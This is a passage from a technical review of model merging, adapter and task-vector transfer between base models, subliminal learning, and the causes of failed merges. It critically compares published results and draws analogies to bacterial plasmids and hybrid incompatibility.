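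Chen and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified transformer with one layer. Each adapter's change responds to the wording of its own training questions, so a two-step question partly triggers both. The output then blends two separate answers, but the right answer requires using the result of the first step as the input to the second. The proof covers only that simple network, but the experiments used models with up to 70 billion weights. Adding adapters can give one model two skills, as in the Fisher–Muller effect, without enabling it to use the result of one skill in the other. Applying the adapters in turn might work better, because the second adapter's input would include the first answer.

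### How far the plasmid comparison holds

Like a plasmid, an adapter is small and separable, and it can enter a host that does not descend from the donor. Folding an adapter into a model's weights is like the F plasmid in Cooper's bacteria inserting itself into the chromosome. The cell's descendants then inherit the plasmid as part of the chromosome.

Adapters are less like plasmids in how they are copied. A plasmid replicates inside its host, and some plasmids can also transfer themselves to another cell. An adapter does neither and stays in a repository until someone downloads it, so transformation, the uptake of loose DNA, may be a closer comparison. A plasmid that slows its host's growth can still persist if it transfers quickly enough, but a harmful adapter spreads only when people choose to use it.

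But people can choose adapters badly, because they often have little more than a name and a description to go on. Aharon and colleagues searched Hugging Face for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adapters and randomly chose 40 of the results. Of the 35 that loaded, 10 barely changed the weights. Adapters that do have an effect can burden the host, as plasmids often do. Aharon and colleagues found that an adapter trained for mathematics and one trained for general language tasks each lowered the same model's GSM8K score by about five points when attached alone.

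Host range is a more serious difference between plasmids and adapters. Some plasmids work in many species, but *GRAFT* (2026) notes that LoraHub and its successors assume that every adapter comes from the same base model. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) says that developers who replace a base model normally have to retrain its adapters or discard them. In most composition experiments, the host is an exact copy of the model the adapters were trained on, so these experiments provide little evidence about transfer into a host with a different history.

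Aharon and colleagues drew 80 adapters in all, including a second sample of 40 for a Mistral model. Only 6 passed their two checks, which required the right base and a change of reasonable size. Many of the other 74 may still work well on the base they were made for. But even a neighbouring version of that base may be too different. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had been made for Llama 3, and adding it to the four sound adapters lowered the GSM8K score from 61.5 per cent, in a repeat of the earlier merge, to 38.1 per cent. The same adapter had looked normal on short test prompts. Aharon and colleagues blame the mismatched base, although this adapter's change was also almost three times as large as the largest of the other four, which may explain some of the damage.

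Adapters also differ from plasmids in how they are inherited. A dividing bacterium usually passes its plasmids to both daughter cells, but a model fine-tuned from a base model does not inherit an adapter kept in a separate file. The developer has to merge the adapter into the base model's weights before fine-tuning, or attach it afterwards to weights that have changed since the adapter was trained. A popular adapter can therefore give a trait to thousands of running models without any of their descendants having it.

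## Moving adapters and task vectors between base models

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* that repeating old fine-tuning on a new base model may be impossible if privacy rules or storage limits have forced the developer to delete the training data. Several research groups have therefore tried to translate the old adapter or task vector for use on the new base. If this worked well, traits could pass between separate model families through weights alone, as some plasmids pass between species.

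### Why an update is tied to its base

The most obvious obstacle is a difference in shape between the models. An update for a matrix with 3,072 rows doesn't fit a matrix with 2,048, and an update for the thirtieth layer has no corresponding layer in a model with 24. Models may also have different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into the units a model reads. If one tokeniser cuts a sentence into 12 units and another cuts it into 15, the two models compute their features at different points in the text.

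Even when a task vector fits another model, the weights it changes may have a different function there, so adding it can destroy an unrelated ability. For example, networks A and B from the discussion of averaging have the same two units in opposite orders. The first unit handles positive inputs in A and negative inputs in B. Suppose fine-tuning teaches A to double positive inputs by raising its first unit's outgoing weight from 1 to 2. The task vector is +1 for that weight and zero for the rest. Adding it to B raises the first unit's outgoing weight from −1 to 0. B still returns positive inputs unchanged, but it now returns zero for every negative input.

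Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, describe the general problem. If a layer receives the input x, and g records how the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs, a step of simple gradient descent changes the layer's weights by −ηgxᵀ, where η is the size of the step. The task vector is the sum of these steps:

τ = −Σ ηₜgₜxₜᵀ

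Every term depends on how the base model represents the layer's input and output. Another base may use different internal coordinates for both.

There is still some reason to expect translation to work. Son and colleagues compared two versions of the image model CLIP that had the same architecture but were trained on different sets of images. The individual feature values of the two models had almost nothing in common, but images that were similar in one model were largely similar in the other. The models had therefore arranged the images in a similar way, but in different coordinates.

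### From a new release to an unrelated model

Translation should become harder as the two bases have less in common. The table ranks the cases from most to least closely related.

| Relationship | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same model after further training | Features have shifted, but the layers still correspond | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also reads images |
| Same architecture, separate pretraining | Internal coordinates | Two versions of CLIP ViT-B/16 |
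| Same general design, different size | Coordinates, matrix sizes and sometimes the number of layers | CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 |
| Similar designs from different developers | All of these, plus the tokeniser and training methods | Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.2 |
| Different kinds of architecture | Also the operations that the layers perform | A Transformer and a model with Mamba-style layers |

You can't always tell from a model's name which case applies. A new release may be the old model with more training, or a model with the same layout that was trained from scratch. Only the first row describes a single family, because all the others involve separate pretraining runs.

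### Translation from weights alone

TransFusion, a method by Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, extends Git Re-Basin. It finds the order of one transformer's units that best matches another's, then reorders the task vector the same way. For networks A and B, this would move the +1 to the second unit, and B would learn to double positive inputs. A transformer's attention layers consist of parallel parts called heads. TransFusion pairs the heads first, then reorders the units within each pair, so units from different heads don't get mixed.

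TransFusion needs both sets of weights but no data. Its main test moved task vectors between two separately trained versions of CLIP ViT-B/16. Accuracy rose by 4.95 points on satellite images, 3.64 on house numbers, 1.10 on traffic signs and 0.21 on textures. Very little of the source models' skill carried over, since the target had scored between 43 and 49 per cent on these tasks before the transfer, while the fine-tuned source models scored well above 95 per cent on all but textures. TransFusion did prevent the damage caused by adding the task vectors without reordering them, which lowered all four scores, including a 22-point drop on house numbers.

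The results on text were similar. In classifying sentences as favourable or unfavourable, where guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy, the translated update raised accuracy from 50.7 to 56.7 per cent.

Cross-LoRA, by Xia and colleagues, attempts the harder task of moving adapters between models from different developers. It breaks each pair of corresponding weight matrices into directions ranked by strength, aligns the strongest directions of the two models, and projects the adapter onto them. It also needs no data, and took less than ten minutes in their tests.

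However, the published formula doesn't show how this translates the adapter. Its last step multiplies matrices whose dimensions are compatible only if the source and target matrices are the same size. When they are, the alignment is exact and the source's directions drop out of the calculation, leaving the part of the original adapter that lies along the target's strongest directions, still in the source's coordinates. So unless the software differs from the formula, the method filters the adapter without translating it.

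Xia and colleagues tested four models with between 1.5 and 3 billion weights, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma series, on four multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Across all 16 results, the unmodified models averaged 72.0 per cent, the models with transferred adapters 72.5, and those with directly trained adapters 72.9. The paper reports average relative gains of 0.85 per cent for transfer and 0.98 per cent for direct training, but the individual scores in its table give averages of 0.67 and 1.32 per cent.

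These differences are too small to show that a skill moved from one base model to another. Two of the 16 results account for almost four-fifths of the total gain from transfer, and four others showed no change. On the easier science test, an adapter that Xia and colleagues had only resized to fit LLaMA scored 83.2 per cent, against 83.3 for Cross-LoRA. Their main comparison also lacks a random update of the same size as a control, which matters because random numbers produced nearly the same gain as real adapters in the earlier experiments with public adapters.

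The largest average gain that Xia and colleagues cite, 2.63 per cent, came from moving adapters from Gemma to LLaMA, which differ in both attention layers and activation functions. This does not clearly fit their conclusion that transfer works best between models that are similar in those respects.

According to *GRAFT*, LoRA-X makes an adapter portable by confining it during training to the source model's main directions. The method then projects the adapter onto compatible directions in the target model, without further training or access to the original data. It can't transfer an ordinary adapter that has already been trained. A related method, ProLoRA, can, but Xia and colleagues report that researchers have applied both methods mainly to image generators. Their success would therefore provide little evidence about whether adapters can transfer a language model's behaviour.

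### Translation with a few examples

A developer who has a few labelled examples of the task can use them to find out which parts of an old update suit the new base. The method GradFix, from Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the target's loss on the examples. The examples vote on the direction. GradFix then keeps a change from the source only if it has the winning direction:

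δᵢ = ατᵢ if τᵢ and −gᵢ have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i and α sets the strength of the update. If the votes give the correct signs, no product gᵢδᵢ is positive, so to a first approximation, a small enough update cannot raise the loss.

GradFix can block a harmful change but can't move a useful one to a different unit. With networks A and B, it would discard the +1 for B's first unit, because that unit plays no part in handling positive inputs, but it would not add 1 to the second unit, where the change belongs, leaving B unchanged. The method also needs the two models to have matching weights.

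GradFix raised average accuracy on five image tasks with CLIP ViT-B/16 from 54.4 to 64.5 per cent, using one labelled example per class. Fine-tuning on the full data gave 94.7 per cent. Fine-tuning the target on the same images GradFix used reached 59.9 per cent, so some of the gain came from the examples themselves. With five images per class, GradFix's lead over this baseline fell from 4.6 points to 2.6.

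The language results are better evidence that the old task vector helped. GradFix moved task vectors from T5v1.1 to FLAN-T5 for five tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. With 50 examples per class, the average rose from 43.5 to 58.5 per cent, while training on those examples alone gave 42.3. However, FLAN-T5 is an instruction-tuned version of T5, so the two models may belong to the same family.

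Son and colleagues use their examples to translate the update itself. Their method, BiCo, runs the same examples through both base models and records each layer's inputs and output gradients. It then finds a rotation R_in that best turns the source's inputs into the target's, and a rotation R_out that does the same for the gradients. Applying both to the task vector gives

τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in

For networks A and B, the input rotation would swap the two units, which puts the +1 in the right place. The rotations can also connect layers of different widths. If the models have different numbers of layers, BiCo gives each target layer the update from the source layer at about the same relative depth.

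Both rotations matter. In a test with 100 examples on two versions of CLIP ViT-B/16, aligning only the inputs gave 61.2 per cent, slightly below the 62.2 per cent of the unmodified target model. Aligning only the outputs gave 70.5 per cent, and aligning both gave 79.7 per cent.

The table compares the methods with the untouched target model and with direct fine-tuning on the full data. Scores are average accuracies in per cent, and the first three rows come from a single comparison by Son and colleagues.

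| Method and transfer | Data needed | Untouched target | After transfer | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion, same CLIP architecture | None | 62.2 | 63.7 | 92.9 |
| GradFix, same CLIP architecture | 5 labelled examples per class | 62.2 | 70.8 | 92.9 |
| BiCo, same CLIP architecture | 5 labelled examples per class | 62.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| BiCo, to a wider CLIP | 100 labelled examples per task | 57.7 | 76.5 | 92.9 |
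| BiCo, to a wider and deeper CLIP | 100 labelled examples per task | 73.0 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| BiCo, T5-3B to T5-Large | 200 labelled examples per task | 71.1 | 76.1 | 86.8 |
| GradFix, T5v1.1 to FLAN-T5 | 50 labelled examples per class | 43.5 | 58.5 | 89.4 |
| Cross-LoRA, between developers | None | 72.0 | 72.5 | 72.9 |

(For the wider and deeper CLIP, Son and colleagues give the untouched average as 70.29, but their eight scores average 72.96.)

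TransFusion closed 5 per cent of the gap between the untouched target and direct training on the pair of CLIP models in the first three rows, GradFix 28 per cent and BiCo 58 per cent. BiCo's result is good evidence that a skill can transfer between separately pretrained models. BiCo also worked between models of different sizes, which shows that the models don't need identical matrices.

Part of the gain here also comes from the labelled examples. Five per class means 50 images for a digit task but 1,985 for a task with 397 kinds of scene. In the transfer to a wider CLIP, a single training step on the same five images per class raised the target's score from 57.7 to 67.2 per cent, while BiCo reached 78.5. One step is very little training, so BiCo's advantage over an ordinary fine-tune on those images is probably smaller than this gap. For the T5 transfer, Son and colleagues transferred only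 the encoder and trained a new classifier on top of both the untouched and the transferred model.

The GradFix experiments also combined task vectors from five CLIP models that had different pretraining but had learned the same image task. GradFix filtered the vectors to suit a sixth model before merging them. Across five such tasks, the sixth model averaged 67.4 per cent with the filtered vectors, compared with 54.4 with no vectors added and 39.6 with unfiltered ones. Recombination across model families is therefore possible in a limited sense, though here the parents contributed versions of one skill rather than different skills.

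### An old adapter as a starting point

GRAFT has a more modest goal than these methods. It chooses an existing adapter for a related task, fits it roughly to the new base and then trains it on the new task. If X_S and X_T are the features that the source and target compute for the same text, it finds a matrix T for which

X_TT ≈ X_S

The adapter then receives the target's features in a form closer to the features it was trained on. After training, GRAFT combines T with the adapter's A matrix, so the finished file works like any other adapter for the target.

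The paper tested this by moving adapters from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This is the easiest case in the ranking because the target is from the same family and has had further training on images. Over ten text tasks, the reused adapters averaged 83.3 per cent after training, compared with 82.2 for adapters trained on the same data from random starting values. Scores improved by 4.6 points on one task, judging whether a short story answers a question, and fell by almost a point on another.

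The comparison doesn't include scores for the untouched target model or for the translated adapters before further training, so it can't show how much of the original skill transferred. The reused adapters also had ranks from 8 to 128, while the new ones all had rank 16, so some of the 1.17-point gain may come from a difference in capacity.

A second test, on five tasks with images, avoided that problem. The reused adapters were already built for Qwen2.5-VL, so they needed no translation, and each new adapter had the same capacity as the one it was compared with. Even so, starting from an old adapter gave only a modest gain of 2.13 points. A developer also can't assume that the adapter's other traits survive thousands of examples of new training.

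### The Darwin Family

In *Darwin Family*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) at VIDRAFT, a company in Seoul, make the much bolder claim that their eight merged models include a successful cross between different architectures. Their system evolves 14 numbers that set each parent's share in different parts of the child. To guide the search, it also measures how strongly each part of a parent responds to reasoning questions.

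Kim and colleagues' main result comes from merging two models in the same family. The father of Darwin-27B-Opus is Qwen3.5-27B, and the mother is a fine-tuned model with the same base. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the father scored 85.5 per cent, the mother 86.2 and the child 86.9. A plain average of the parents scored 86.1. The test has 198 questions, so the child's lead over its mother is between one and two questions. Kim and colleagues averaged repeated runs, which reduces random variation in the answers but not the effect of chance in which questions the test includes. They also chose the final merge by its performance on reasoning benchmarks, which can inflate its score.

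Darwin-4B-Genesis is the child that does cross family lines. Its father, Darwin-4B-David, descends from Google's Gemma-4, and its mother is Qwen3.5-4B. Kim and colleagues say it combines Transformer attention with parts from Mamba, an architecture that processes text by updating a running summary, and that it beats both parents on "targeted reasoning benchmarks".

The published scores don't establish this. The paper lists Genesis at about 60 per cent on GPQA Diamond and its father at 85.0. The father's figure seems to come from a majority vote over eight answers, so the true difference may be smaller. The paper also lists Genesis at 92 per cent on CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture, but gives no CLIcK scores for the model's parents. The flagship, which has almost seven times as many weights, scored only 75.3 on CLIcK, so the test conditions may have differed.

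The method also leaves the main problem unsolved, because it doesn't check whether the parents use the same internal coordinates. Kim and colleagues decide which matrices to combine by scoring each pair on its role in the network, its dimensions and its shape. Two matrices can match perfectly on all three and still use different internal coordinates, as networks A and B do. The merging formula doesn't solve this either, because it adds each parent's changes to a shared base, which Genesis's parents lack. Genesis might work because it keeps enough of one parent intact. To show that it inherited from both, Kim and colleagues would need to identify an ability that came from the mother model and test whether it disappears when they remove that model's contribution. They acknowledge that their high-performing models need parents with a common base and that merging across bases at scale "remains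 an open challenge".

### Crossing through training data

Behaviour can pass between model families through text even when weights can't be transferred. If a developer trains a model on answers written by a model from another family, the student learns the behaviour in its own parameter space. Different matrix sizes and tokenisers don't matter, because the student never receives the teacher's weights.

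The flagship Darwin model's mother learned from reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that is unrelated to Qwen and whose weights are not public. The mother averaged 77.6 per cent on nine tests, about a point above the father. The Qwen family may therefore have gained something useful from Claude through text, and an ordinary merge within the family may then have passed some of it on to the flagship model.

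Trans-LoRA moves an adapter the same way. According to GRAFT, it starts with a few examples of the task, generates many more, and filters out any that don't resemble real examples. The source model with its adapter then acts as the teacher for a new adapter on the target model. Xia and colleagues describe the method as effective across model families, but note that its synthetic data may not represent the original task well and that the transfer takes about as long as training the original adapter did. The new adapter copies the old one's behaviour, so it may lose a trait that the synthetic examples never bring out.

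In subliminal learning, by contrast, a trait passes through data that seem unrelated to it. For example, when a teacher model with a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, a student trained on those lists also comes to prefer owls. Unlike ordinary training on a teacher's text, this effect depends heavily on the teacher and student having the same or closely matched base models.

A short calculation suggests why. Let the teacher be the base plus a small change τ, and let the student start from the same base. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the base's weights affect its outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jτ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

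Δ = ηJᵀJτ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

τ · Δ = η‖Jτ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's change affects its outputs on those inputs, copying them moves the student some way along τ, which may encode both the fondness for owls and the slight differences in the numbers. With a different base, the student's step depends on its own sensitivities and on the other differences between the two models, so it isn't guaranteed to move towards the teacher's trait. The calculation covers only one small step, and movement along τ need not include the part responsible for the trait.

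Subliminal learning, much like a raw task vector, is therefore unreliable for moving a trait between unrelated model families. Training data that displays the trait openly transfers it more reliably, but developers are also more likely to notice it.

### Narrow skills and broad traits

None of these experiments shows a broad behavioural trait, such as a tendency to flatter users or to refuse dangerous requests, transferring between separate families through weights alone. They tested narrower abilities, such as recognising house numbers or choosing the right answer to a science question. BiCo has the best evidence of transfer between separate families, but it needs labelled examples of the task, so some information about the skill reaches the target through data. TransFusion and Cross-LoRA use no data, and their gains were small.

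Narrow tests may also miss side effects. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues checked whether their transferred updates harmed CLIP's recognition of unfamiliar kinds of image, and found losses of less than half a point. That is encouraging, but an update may do little harm simply because it transfers little skill.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. A researcher could train an adapter that gives a Llama model an easily recognised habit, translate the adapter for a Qwen model without using examples of the habit, and check whether the Qwen model shows the habit in conversations on unrelated subjects. The habit would need to appear more often than it does in the same Qwen model with no update or with a random update of the same size. Comparing the translated adapter with one trained directly on Qwen would show how much of the habit had transferred.

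## Why some merges fail

A merge can fail even when each parent works well alone. One possible cause is mismatched coordinates, meaning that the parents' units are in different orders or at different scales. Another is drift, in which long separate training moves the parents' weights so far apart that their changes interfere. A third is functional conflict, in which the parents have learned contradictory answers to the same inputs.

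These causes need different remedies. Aligning the hidden units before averaging corrects mismatched coordinates, and stopping the parents' training earlier limits drift. Neither remedy helps when the parents give conflicting answers to the same input. Gilestro compared drift with conflict directly and concluded that conflict causes the failures.

### Harmless changes that clash

He models a failed merge on Bateson–Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility, an account of reproductive isolation. Suppose an ancestral population has variant *a* of one gene and variant *b* of another. *A* replaces *a* in one isolated population, and *B* replaces *b* in a second. *A* works well with *b*, and *B* works well with *a*, so both populations stay healthy. But no animal carries both *A* and *B* until the populations cross, so natural selection has had no chance to remove that combination if it is harmful.

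The number of untested combinations grows faster than the number of differences between two populations. With K genetic differences, K(K − 1)/2 pairs might clash, so 10 differences give 45 pairs and 20 give 190. In Gilestro's simulation, hybrids did as well as their parents while the two lineages were similar. As the lineages diverged, the hybrids' fitness fell below that of the common ancestor, and it fell sooner when more of the pairs were incompatible.

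The exact equivalent in AI would be two models that never learned contradictory answers but still could not merge after alignment. Models with opposite answers to one question are a looser match, because *A* and *B* are variants of different genes and a hybrid can carry both, while the two answers are alternatives for the same place, like alleles of one gene.

### One prompt, two conventions

Suppose parent A responds to "sort this list" with an ascending list and parent B with a descending one. Let p_A be the probability that the merged model answers as A would, and p_B the probability that it answers as B would. No single answer can match both, so p_A + p_B ≤ 1, and the two error rates must add up to at least 1:

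(1 − p_A) + (1 − p_B) ≥ 1

On these prompts, the model's average error over the two conventions is therefore at least one half. If the conventions conflict on a share c of all the test questions, the average error over the whole test is at least c/2. No merging method or further training can reduce the error below this bound.

Adding "ascending" or "descending" to the prompt removes the contradiction, because the model now receives two different inputs and can answer both correctly. Any reliable cue would work, such as a label for the user or a separate output layer for each task. But the cue doesn't guarantee a good merge. If A's fine-tuning data never included the word "descending", the training didn't teach A to drop its usual order when the word appears, so the merged model may still confuse the two orders.

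A merged model can also do much worse than the bound requires. Suppose it sorts five numbers one at a time and is equally likely at each step to pick the smallest remaining number, as A would, or the largest, as B would. It makes four such choices before only one number is left, so it produces a fully ascending list with probability 1/16 and a fully descending one with the same probability. Its average score over the two conventions is about 6 per cent, while either parent would score 50 per cent.

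### Tests of conflict and separation

Gilestro trained pairs of small networks to sort images into ten classes. He measured the error barrier between each pair before and after aligning them by reordering and rescaling their units.

| Pair of networks | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different random starts | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Same images, conflicting labels | 0.502 | 0.497 |

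Alignment removed almost the whole barrier between the same-task networks but had almost no effect on the barrier between the other pair. As Gilestro increased the share of classes with conflicting labels, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03, which is worse than the roughly 0.10 expected from guessing among ten classes.

The alignment method doesn't guarantee the best match between two networks. Gilestro checked only that it could recover a reordered and rescaled copy of a single network, which is an easier problem. Some of the remaining barrier could therefore be due to a coordinate mismatch, but a mismatch is unlikely to explain a barrier of 0.5, given how well the same method worked on the same-task pair.

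He then looked for a true Bateson–Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility, which must arise without any conflict. He made two copies of a trained network and trained each on the classes the other lacked, with a different input convention, for up to 6.4 times as long as the original training. Each copy scored about 0.50 alone because it had forgotten the other's classes. The network made by averaging the two copies scored 0.955 no matter how long they had trained separately, and no barrier remained after alignment.

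Gilestro calls this the strongest Fisher–Muller effect in his paper. But a network can forget only classes it could once recognise, so the original network must already have recognised the missing ones. Averaging the two copies equally halves each one's departure from the original, which may restore old abilities as well as combine new ones. The two networks may also have shown no incompatibility only because they had not diverged enough. In Gilestro's simulation, hybrids stayed healthy until the lineages had accumulated enough differences.

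Language models gave similar results. Two adapters learned opposite conventions for ambiguous questions, such as a request to sort a list without saying in which direction. When all the shared training was in conflict, the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 on these questions in three repeats, while the parents scored between 0.23 and 0.25. Adapters with the same amount of training on unrelated skills merged without harm.

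The contradiction explains only part of these merged models' low scores. It means that no merge can satisfy both parents, but keeping one parent unmerged would still have scored higher. The rest of the loss must come from how averaging mixes the two habits, perhaps as in the list example.

### Predicting a failed merge

If conflict is what breaks a merge, developers could detect the problem in advance by asking both parents the same questions. Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of adapters, from 13 training conditions repeated with three random seeds. Some pairs learned opposite conventions for the same prompts. Others learned the same convention from the same prompts, or trained for longer on unrelated tasks. He then measured the damage from merging each pair:

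merge penalty = accuracy when each task goes to the parent trained for it − accuracy of the merged model

This is the same quantity as the headroom in his comparison of routing and averaging. He compares it to hybrid load, which measures how far a hybrid falls short of the fitness that the genes of both parents could provide together.

He took several measurements of each pair before merging. One was the cosine between the parents' weight changes, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

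| Measurement before merging | Rank correlation with merge penalty |
|---|---|
| How often the parents answered differently | 0.45 |
| How often they answered differently and both were confident | 0.46 |
| Cosine, without the pairs that shared prompts and agreed | 0.60 |
| Cosine, with those pairs included | 0.03 |

The cosine at first looked like the best predictor, but oddly, parents with more similar weight changes merged worse. This was a result of which pairs were tested. Training on the same prompts makes weight changes more similar, and at first the only parents that shared prompts had conflicting answers, so the cosine reflected shared training data. Once Gilestro added parents that shared prompts and agreed, the correlation almost vanished. Other measures based on weight changes, including the model kinship of Hu and colleagues, could have the same problem if related training data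 and conflicting answers tend to occur together.

Confident disagreement between parents predicted damage no better than disagreement of any kind. Gilestro had expected it to do better, since parents may differ harmlessly when one of them doesn't know the answer. The correlation for disagreement fell to between 0.35 and 0.40 when he predicted each training condition from the others. With so few conditions, he couldn't show that any one measurement predicted damage significantly better than another.

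Part of the relationship may follow from the definition of the penalty. If the test scores the shared questions under both conventions, sending each task to its own parent can satisfy both, but no single model can, so conflicting pairs must lose accuracy when merged. Even so, running a short set of questions takes little compute and can warn of a problem that may not be visible in the weights.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, also found that measurements of weights predicted failure poorly. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each of eight language tasks and merged all 28 possible pairs. With four of five merging methods, pairs lost significantly more accuracy when their last-layer features for the same inputs were further apart. None of the four measures based on weight changes had a significant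 relationship with the accuracy loss.

The p-values for feature distance with those four methods were between 0.001 and 0.006, which for 28 pairs implies correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. A weight measure with a true correlation of 0.3 could easily have missed significance in so small a sample. A model also computes its next word from these features, so a large distance between the parents' features may partly indicate that the parents will give different answers, which is close to what Gilestro measured by asking questions.

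Cao and colleagues support their measure with a theorem. If two parents' features for an input are a distance Δ apart, a merged model's features can't be closer than Δ/2 to both, so their squared distance from at least one parent's features is at least Δ²/4. But a model's features can change without changing its answer. The theorem also assumes that every mixture of the parents has a low loss on the training data, which excludes many of the failures it is supposed to explain.

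One failed merge looks like a clash of answering conventions. Averaging eight specialist models built on Qwen2.5-14B reduced accuracy on WNLI, a two-answer task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5 to 12.7 per cent. A model that had merely lost the skill could score about 50 by guessing, so this one must have been reversing its answers or giving them in the wrong form. Accuracy on RTE, a similar task, fell only from 93.9 to 88.8. The merged model may have applied another task's answering convention to WNLI, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

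Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the combination of tasks and not on the merging method. In their statistical test, task had a very strong effect and method had no significant effect. The choice of tasks clearly matters, but they understate the importance of the method. With Llama-3.1-8B, DARE lost an average of 66 per cent of the specialists' accuracy, while plain averaging lost 22 per cent.

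They also tried using feature distance to choose better partners. In one group of eight public adapters, the worst-affected task lost 71 per cent of its score. Replacing that task's adapter with one whose features were closer to the others' reduced the group's worst loss to less than 20 per cent. But they already knew which adapter had failed, so this was not a blind prediction.

### Does longer training harm merging?

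Gilestro's case against drift also depends on a test of training time. He trained pairs of adapters on unrelated tasks for 1 to 12 epochs, or passes through the data. With longer training, the merged model's accuracy on the parents' tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.95, and accuracy improved with every random seed.

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found that specialists trained for longer produced worse merges with most merging methods. They trained specialists for 2 to 2,048 steps and merged seven or eight at a time. For the image model CLIP ViT-B/32, extending full fine-tuning from 256 to 2,048 steps raised the specialists' average accuracy from 88.4 to 90.0 per cent. But when merged with task arithmetic, TIES or DARE, the 2,048-step specialists scored about three points lower than the 256-step ones.

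Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler found in *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) that the effect depends on the merging method. They trained adapters on Qwen 3.5 models for five kinds of task and measured training time in multiples of T*, the point at which a specialist's loss on held-out data was lowest. The table compares selected results from the three papers.

| Parents | Merging method | Training times compared | Accuracy of the merge (%) |
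|---|---|---|---|
| Two adapters, unrelated tasks (Gilestro) | Adapter merge | 1 and 12 epochs | 76 → 95 |
| Eight full fine-tunes, CLIP ViT-L/14 (Horoi and colleagues) | Equal average | 512 and 2,048 steps | 79.1 → 79.4 |
| The same | TIES | 512 and 2,048 steps | 87.7 → 86.2 |
| Eight adapters, CLIP ViT-B/32 (Horoi and colleagues) | Equal average | 128 and 2,048 steps | 65.4 → 60.3 |
| The same | TIES | 128 and 2,048 steps | 66.9 → 50.7 |
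| Five adapters, Qwen 3.5-4B, mathematics score (Kozodoi and colleagues) | Equal average | 0.25 and 5 times T* | 64.8 → 20.3 |
| The same | TIES | 0.25 and 3 times T* | 60.3 → 66.7 |

Horoi and colleagues found that longer training reduced the accuracy of averaged adapters but had little effect on averages of fully fine-tuned models. Gilestro cites their paper, along with one by Kozodoi and colleagues, as a report that longer training harms plain averaging. That is true of the Kozodoi results, but true of the Horoi results only for adapters.

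Some of the disagreement may come from how much training each experiment starts with. Horoi and colleagues' merges also improved with training at first, then peaked and declined. If one epoch left Gilestro's adapters undertrained, twelve may only have brought them to that peak. He also merged two parents at a time, while the other groups merged between five and eight. Merging more parents leaves less of each parent's change in an average and creates more chances for interference.

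The training data may matter too. Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the training examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss. They measured memorisation by comparing models trained with and without a given example. Training on a hard example raised the model's confidence in the right answer by 0.21 after 256 steps and 0.45 after 2,048. For easy examples, the difference stayed near zero.

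Merging then destroyed much of what the specialists had memorised. More than half of the examples that a specialist got right and the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30 per cent. But removing the hardest examples from training also made the merges worse, so some of that knowledge was useful. Gilestro's tasks are computer-generated puzzles with exact rules, which probably contain fewer oddities and mislabelled examples to memorise. If memorisation explains the failed merges, longer training would do less harm on those tasks.

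The evidence that memorisation causes the parents' weight changes to conflict is weaker. Between 4 and 2,048 training steps, the share of important weights that two parents changed in opposite directions rose only from 7.2 to 8.0 per cent. A measure that Horoi and colleagues call variance rose about 600-fold, but it is the average squared size of the changes, so it would increase with longer training even if all the parents changed their weights identically.

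Their image experiments still count against the idea that only functional conflict breaks merges. They tested each merged model with a separate output layer for each task, so two tasks could give different answers to the same image without conflict. Longer training harmed most of the merges anyway, so drift can do damage without contradictory answers. However, most of the losses for fully fine-tuned models were a few points, far less than the near-total failures Gilestro produced with conflicting labels.

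The results for TIES are harder to reconcile. Long adapter training hurt TIES more than other merging methods in experiments by Horoi and colleagues, but helped it in those by Kozodoi and colleagues. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that TIES removes the noise that extra training adds, and attribute the difference between the studies to their larger language models and higher adapter rank. Rank is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Horoi and colleagues tried ranks from 16 to 256 on an image model, higher ranks made the decline smaller but did not turn it into a gain.

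The two groups also used TIES differently. Kozodoi and colleagues kept half of each adapter's changes, while Horoi and colleagues kept 10 to 30 per cent and retuned both this fraction and the strength of the combined change for every merge. Longer training generally makes weight changes larger, which could have helped to compensate if the strength in the Qwen experiments was fixed and too low.

With parents trained to T*, plain averaging on the 4-billion-weight Qwen model scored 45.6 per cent in mathematics, compared with 61.6 for the untouched base. This collapse is also surprising because an equal average of five adapters keeps only a fifth of each change. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the method only as an equal-weight combination of the experts. If their software averaged the adapters' A and B matrices separately, cross terms between adapters may have caused some of the damage.

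They advise developers who merge with TIES to train specialists past T*, but other methods scored higher with the 2-billion-weight model. The best TIES scores averaged 39.5 per cent over four kinds of task, compared with 40.5 for plain averaging and 44.1 for a greedy soup. Each average uses the method's best training time for each kind of task, so no single merged model achieved these averages.

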